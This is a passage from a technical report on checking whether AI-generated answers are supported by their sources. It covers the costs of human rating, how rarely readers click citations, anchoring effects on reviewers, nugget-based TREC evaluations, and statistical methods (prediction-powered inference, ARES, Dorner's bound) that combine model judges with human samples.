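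| Arrangement | Hours of rating | Wages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hired rater per claim | 1,667 | $22,000 | $33,000 |
| Three hired raters per claim | 5,000 | $66,000 | $99,000 |
| One specialist per claim | 3,333 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Three hired raters, random sample of 500 answers | 250 | $3,300 | $4,950 |

These totals are proportional to the time per claim, so they would triple if longer sources meant each claim took three minutes. Model raters are far cheaper. Gienapp and colleagues paid $44.70 for 10,556 judgements by GPT-4o. At that rate, 100,000 judgements would cost about $420, although checking claims against long passages would cost more.

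Rating only a sample of answers makes human-only judgement affordable for measuring a system. If 10% of claims are unsupported, a sample of 500 answers would estimate that rate to within about 1 to 3 percentage points, depending on how strongly errors cluster in the same answers. That is enough to detect a large difference between two versions of a system, but not a small one.

Checking a sample doesn't protect the people who read the other 9,500 answers. A person would need about ten minutes to check each answer before it appears. That delay may be acceptable for a report that a doctor will read tomorrow, but not for a search engine.

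### Whether readers check the sources

Developers pay raters to compare answers with their sources. Ordinary readers can do the same by following the citations, but the evidence suggests that they seldom do, so a company probably can't rely on readers alone for human judgement.

The best behavioural data come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Users clicked a link in Google's AI summary in 1% of their visits to search pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. The 1% may be slightly too low, because the researchers matched only the first three links in each summary and collected the summaries a few weeks after the searches.

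People report checking much more often than Pew's records show. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a survey in six countries, 33% of those who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked the links, and 28% said they rarely or never did. The survey and Pew's records measure different things, since someone who clicks "often" may still ignore the links in most searches. But people tend to overstate habits that sound responsible, so Pew's records are better evidence of what they do.

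Chatbot users may be more careful. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 4% of people in 27 markets said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only about 9% of people use chatbots for news, so the share among those users is probably a little under half. Chatbot users were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify something. These are again people's own accounts, from a group with an unusually strong interest in news.

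Citations can also make readers trust an answer more without making it more reliable. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask their own questions on a website that returned short answers from ChatGPT. Participants saw no citations, one or five, and some of those who saw citations were given links taken at random from other people's questions.

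Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though random citations increased trust less than relevant ones. Five citations were no more convincing than one. The "relevant" links were the top Google results for the finished answer, so nobody had established that they supported it. The experiment therefore shows that the presence of a citation affects trust, but it does not show that readers can recognise a supporting source.

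Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). A check meant only moving the mouse over a citation to see the web address, so they compared answers with their sources even less often than this. Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers they checked, but the experiment can't show whether they checked because they already had doubts or began to doubt after seeing an unsuitable address.

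If Pew's 1% applies, an unsupported claim that appears in 10,000 searches will lead to about 100 clicks on a cited source. Some of those readers will open a page unrelated to the claim, and others will leave before they reach the relevant paragraph. So if a company replaces its model rater with a list of links and leaves the checking to readers, hardly anyone will do it.

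## Combining human and model judgement

Few developers can afford to have people check every answer, but many could combine people with a model. Such combinations are the main alternative to human-only judgement, and how well they work depends a good deal on who judges first. A model can label every claim for people to correct, or people can list what a good answer must contain and have a model compare the answers with the list. People can also rate a random sample of answers to measure the error in the model's scores.

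### People who correct a model's labels

In the TREC 2024 study by Thakur and colleagues, NIST's assessors agreed with GPT-4o 72% of the time when they saw its label first and 56% of the time when they worked from scratch. Kappa was about 0.57 in the first condition and 0.33 in the second.

The increase suggests anchoring, in which people lean towards a verdict they saw before forming their own. However, the two conditions used different questions, and the 14 questions with visible labels may have been easier to agree on. A proper test would have used the same sentences in both conditions and assigned them at random to assessors who saw the labels and assessors who didn't.

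Even if anchoring caused the increase, the assessors' labels could have become better or worse. Seeing GPT-4o's label might help a careless assessor notice a supporting sentence, or lead a careful one to accept a mistake. The assessors still changed 28% of the labels. For 6.3% of the pairs, GPT-4o chose full support and the assessor chose no support, about the same as the 5.9% when assessors couldn't see GPT-4o's labels. The researchers think assessors tended to go along with a label unless it was obviously wrong.

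Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether it matters if people see an AI system's verdict before or after making their own judgement. In their first experiment, 150 people read three criminal cases with seven witness statements each and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Half of them, chosen at random, first saw a supposed AI system's verdict and confirmed or changed it. The others gave their own judgement first. The system was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. In this experiment and a second one, wrong verdicts made people less accurate, particularly when people saw them before judging. The participants were laypeople, and witness statements are harder to check than a claim with its source beside it, so trained assessors of faithfulness may be less easily misled.

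Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, a system that estimates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. Officials reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers prisoners at every risk level, but they suggest that officials rarely question the system.

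People may be no better at catching a system's large errors than its smaller ones. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people reviewed an algorithm's estimates of how well others had performed, measured in percentiles. They adjusted 60% of the estimates that were off by at least 26 percentiles and 64% of those with smaller errors. When they adjusted an estimate with a large error, they moved it by an average of 9.6 percentiles, so most of the error would have remained even if they moved it in the right direction.

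In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Dietz warns that overburdened reviewers end up "rubber-stamping" a model's verdicts. Developers often give reviewers' corrections back to the model as examples, so a mistake that a reviewer approved can return as a human-approved label. Dietz also cites Agudo and colleagues as finding that people who see the system's verdict first usually agree with it blindly. However, Agudo and colleagues' own summary reports only lower accuracy, and NIST's assessors didn't agree blindly. Rubber-stamping is a risk, but how common it is probably depends on reviewers' training, pay and time.

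Careless review is also hard to detect. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that when reviewers make few edits, the model may be accurate or the reviewers may not be checking carefully. Frequent disagreement is just as ambiguous. In one study the paper describes, human error explained nearly half of the disagreements between people and a model that extracted quality measures from hospital records. A developer can learn more by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

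One remedy is to have people judge before they see the model's verdict, then let them revise. Agudo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people estimated whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. People who made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, and then gave a final one, were more accurate than those who saw the algorithm's estimate first or never saw it. A model's verdict can therefore help people who have already made their own judgement. But this approach saves no human time, because people still have to judge every answer themselves.

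A warning about AI error takes much less effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such a warning led non-experts to adopt less of an AI system's bias in a simulated medical task.

### Lists of facts that people write first

Dietz recommends a different division of labour in *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*. Specialists decide which facts, known to researchers as nuggets, an answer must contain, and a model then checks every answer for them. Dietz considers models very reliable at this repetitive matching. Specialists who list the nuggets before reading any model output can't be anchored by a model's verdict. In her view, this safeguard works only if models don't write the nuggets.

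DRAGUN, a TREC 2025 track, used this order. Its systems wrote 250-word reports to help readers decide how far to trust a news article. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026) describes how three assessors researched each of 30 articles on the open web before the organisers had any reports to judge. The assessors wrote questions with short expected answers and gave each question 4, 2 or 1 points for importance. For an article in The Verge about Epic Games suing Apple, one 4-point question was what The Verge is. One assessor then merged the three lists into a rubric of at most ten questions.

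After the reports came in, that assessor marked which expected answers each one contained. If a rubric had only a 4-point question and a 1-point question, a report that fully answered the first and missed the second would score 4/5, or 0.8. GPT-OSS 120B later marked the same reports, using two human-marked reports on each article as examples. Its ranking of 26 entries closely matched the assessors', with a Kendall's tau of 0.872.

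In a companion task, systems proposed ten questions that a careful reader should investigate, and tau was only 0.678. This may be partly because the model judged all the proposed questions, while the assessors judged only those that software had picked as closest to the rubric, and the rest got no credit in the human scoring.

The model was less reliable on individual expected answers. It gave the same mark as the assessors 86.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.50, because the assessors marked 86.4% of the expected answers as absent.

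In the main RAG track that year, models first drafted the nuggets from relevant documents and NIST's assessors then edited them, so the drafts may have influenced what the assessors considered important. Either the assessors or GPT-4.1 then marked which nuggets each answer contained. Upadhyay and colleagues published both sets of scores for 20 systems. GPT-4.1's marks reversed the order of only 14 of the 190 pairs of systems, but even with nuggets that people had edited, GPT-4.1 marked too generously and raised every system's score. The average share of essential nuggets that answers fully covered rose from 0.25 to 0.34, and the score of the assessors' top system rose from 0.39 to 0.48.

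Both tracks used these lists to measure whether answers contained the right information, not whether their sources supported it. The method could still help with contextual truth. In the library example, a person who has read all the sources could write that an answer about Saturdays in July must mention the summer closure. A model could then flag an answer that omits the closure, even if a claim-by-claim check would approve it. But the model wouldn't flag the unsupported price of ten cents a page, because the list covers only what an answer must include. Each question also needs its own list, so the method suits a fixed set of test questions better than new questions from users.

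### Correcting a model's average with a human sample

If a model is too generous, people can measure by how much on a sample and subtract the difference. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Suppose a model rates 10,000 of a system's answers and approves 90% of them. People and the model then both rate another 200 answers, chosen at random from the same system. The model approves 178 of these (0.89) and people approve 164 (0.82). The corrected estimate is

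0.90 + (0.82 − 0.89) = 0.83

The precision of this estimate depends on how often people and the model disagree. Suppose the model approves 19 answers that people reject, and rejects 5 that people approve, so they agree on 88%. The variance of the corrected estimate is the variance of the model's verdicts divided by 10,000, plus the variance of the differences between the two raters divided by 200:

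0.090/10,000 + 0.115/200 ≈ 0.00058

The estimate from the 200 human ratings alone has a variance of 0.148/200, or about 0.00074. The correction therefore makes those ratings as informative as about 252 would be without a model.

| Estimate | Share of faithful answers | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, 10,000 answers | 0.90 | ±0.006 |
| People alone, 200 answers | 0.82 | ±0.053 |
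| Corrected | 0.83 | ±0.047 |

The model's own estimate looks by far the most precise, but its margin of error covers only sampling error, not the model's tendency to overrate faithfulness. Rating a million answers with the model would hardly improve the corrected estimate, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 comparisons.

If a model's verdicts are only weakly related to people's, this correction adds more noise than information. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* warns that the result can then be less precise than the human sample alone. The usual solution is a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the human-only one, with less weight on the corrected estimate when the model is a poor judge. In this example, the best weights would make the estimate with 200 human ratings as precise as one from about 281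 human ratings alone.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead uses the rater's error rates. In the simplest version of this idea, the rater approves a share t of the faithful answers and a share f of the unfaithful ones. The share of answers that are faithful is then the rater's overall approval rate minus f, divided by t − f. Here the overall approval rate is 0.90, t is 0.97 and f is 0.53, which gives (0.90 − 0.53)/(0.97 − 0.53), or 0.84.

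### A test on faithfulness ratings

Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023) built prediction-powered inference into *ARES*, a tool for rating RAG systems. A language model writes questions and answers from the developer's documents, including deliberately wrong answers, and ARES trains small models to rate answers using these examples. These models then rate the system's real answers, and ARES uses a set of human labels to correct the average ratings. They tested sets of 25 to 400 human labels and found that the method needed at least 150. Using GPT-4's labels instead of human ones worked less well.

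They tested the faithfulness rater on two collections with human labels, using 200 of those labels for the correction each time:

| Collection | Rater's accuracy on single answers | Estimated share faithful | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations based on Wikipedia | 62.5% | 47.8% | 45.8% |
| News summaries | 84.0% | 83.5% | 85.9% |

Both estimates are close, but this doesn't show that the raters helped. With 200 human labels and no model, the typical error would be about 3.5 percentage points on the first collection and 2.5 on the second. The errors with ARES were 2.0 and 2.4 points.

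The researchers also report that ARES needed 78% fewer human labels than direct human rating. ARES used the same 300 labels for nine systems, while direct rating used 150 new labels for each system, or 1,350 in total. These were mock systems, made by mixing good and bad examples in different proportions. The comparison covered the relevance of passages and answers, not faithfulness.

Sharing labels between real systems is riskier. GPT-OSS overrated one TREC system's citations by 0.11 and another's by 0.31, so a correction measured on the first would have left the second's score much too high.

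### How many human ratings a model can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much any such correction can achieve. If ρ is the correlation between the model's yes-or-no verdicts and the true ones, the model can multiply the value of the human ratings by at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

Their main theorem shows that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when the model agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time but its agreement rate is no higher than the share of answers that are good. The model can then at best double the value of the human ratings, so a developer who would have needed 400 human ratings still needs at least 200, however many answers the model rates.

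The researchers describe this condition as the case where the judge is no better than the model it judges, assuming that judging is about as hard as answering. A rater that approved every answer without reading it would agree with people on exactly the share of answers that are good. The theorem therefore applies to any rater that agrees with people no more often than this. If 95% of a system's answers are faithful, that includes a rater that agrees with people 94% of the time.

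The Qwen check that Mulakkayala and colleagues ran meets the condition, since it agreed with the human annotations on 75% of the claims, while 83% of the claims had support. By Dorner's formula, adding this check could make 200 human-labelled claims as informative as at most about 254 human-labelled claims without it.

The condition doesn't hold in the example with 10,000 answers, because the raters agree on 88% of the answers and only 82% are faithful, so the limit is higher. If the rater makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, the correction can multiply the value of the human ratings by up to 2/ε, which is 3 here. The actual gain was only 1.4, even with the best weights.

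A more accurate rater can save much more, but the savings shrink as the system improves. The last two rows below assume that the rater errs equally often in both directions.

| Share of faithful answers | Agreement with people | What 200 human ratings are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 88% | 281 |
| 82% | 98% | about 1,350 |
| 98% | 98% | about 260 |

Experiments with models from 2024 and earlier mostly gave gains below two. Dorner and colleagues had models judge answers to multiple-choice questions and compare chatbot responses. The gain exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B or, slightly, when the rater gave its confidence as a number instead of answering yes or no. Raters have improved a great deal since then, but so have the systems they rate.

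The theorem assumes that the human labels are correct and that people rate a random sample. Choosing the sample more carefully, for example by rating easy and hard questions separately, might help somewhat, but it rarely did much better in the researchers' tests. Savings can also be larger when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, which may be the case when the error is an added detail.

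The same mathematics applies to human raters. If crowd workers stand in for experts and agree with them no more often than a rater who approved every answer would, the crowd workers' ratings can at best double the value of the experts' ratings. A developer who buys cheap human ratings instead of using a model may need the same kind of correction.

### A reliable average and a safe answer

Correcting the average doesn't change the model's verdict on any single answer. In the example, the developer knows that about 83% of the answers are faithful, but the model still approves 9,000 of the 10,000, and if the sample is typical, about 960 of those are unfaithful. Similarly, in the first ARES test, the average was off by only two points, but the rater was wrong about more than a third of the answers. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* cites an extreme case from research on conversational systems, where automatic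 scores ranked the systems exactly as people did, but their agreement with people on single responses was as low as 0.12.

To protect users from particular unfaithful answers, people have to review individual answers, and a model can help choose which ones. Suppose people review only the 1,000 answers that the model rejects, at ten minutes each. That takes about 170 hours, compared with almost 1,700 for all 10,000. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they will find about 770 unfaithful answers, whereas a random 1,000 would contain about 170. Removing these 770 lowers the unfaithful share of the answers users see from 17% to about 10%. A model can therefore make human review far more productive even if it adds little to the precision of an average.

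The reviewers would know that the model had rejected every answer they saw, which could make them too ready to reject those answers as well. The developer can reduce this bias by mixing in some unmarked answers that the model approved. If those are a random sample of the approved answers, the developer can also use them to estimate how many unfaithful answers the model approves.
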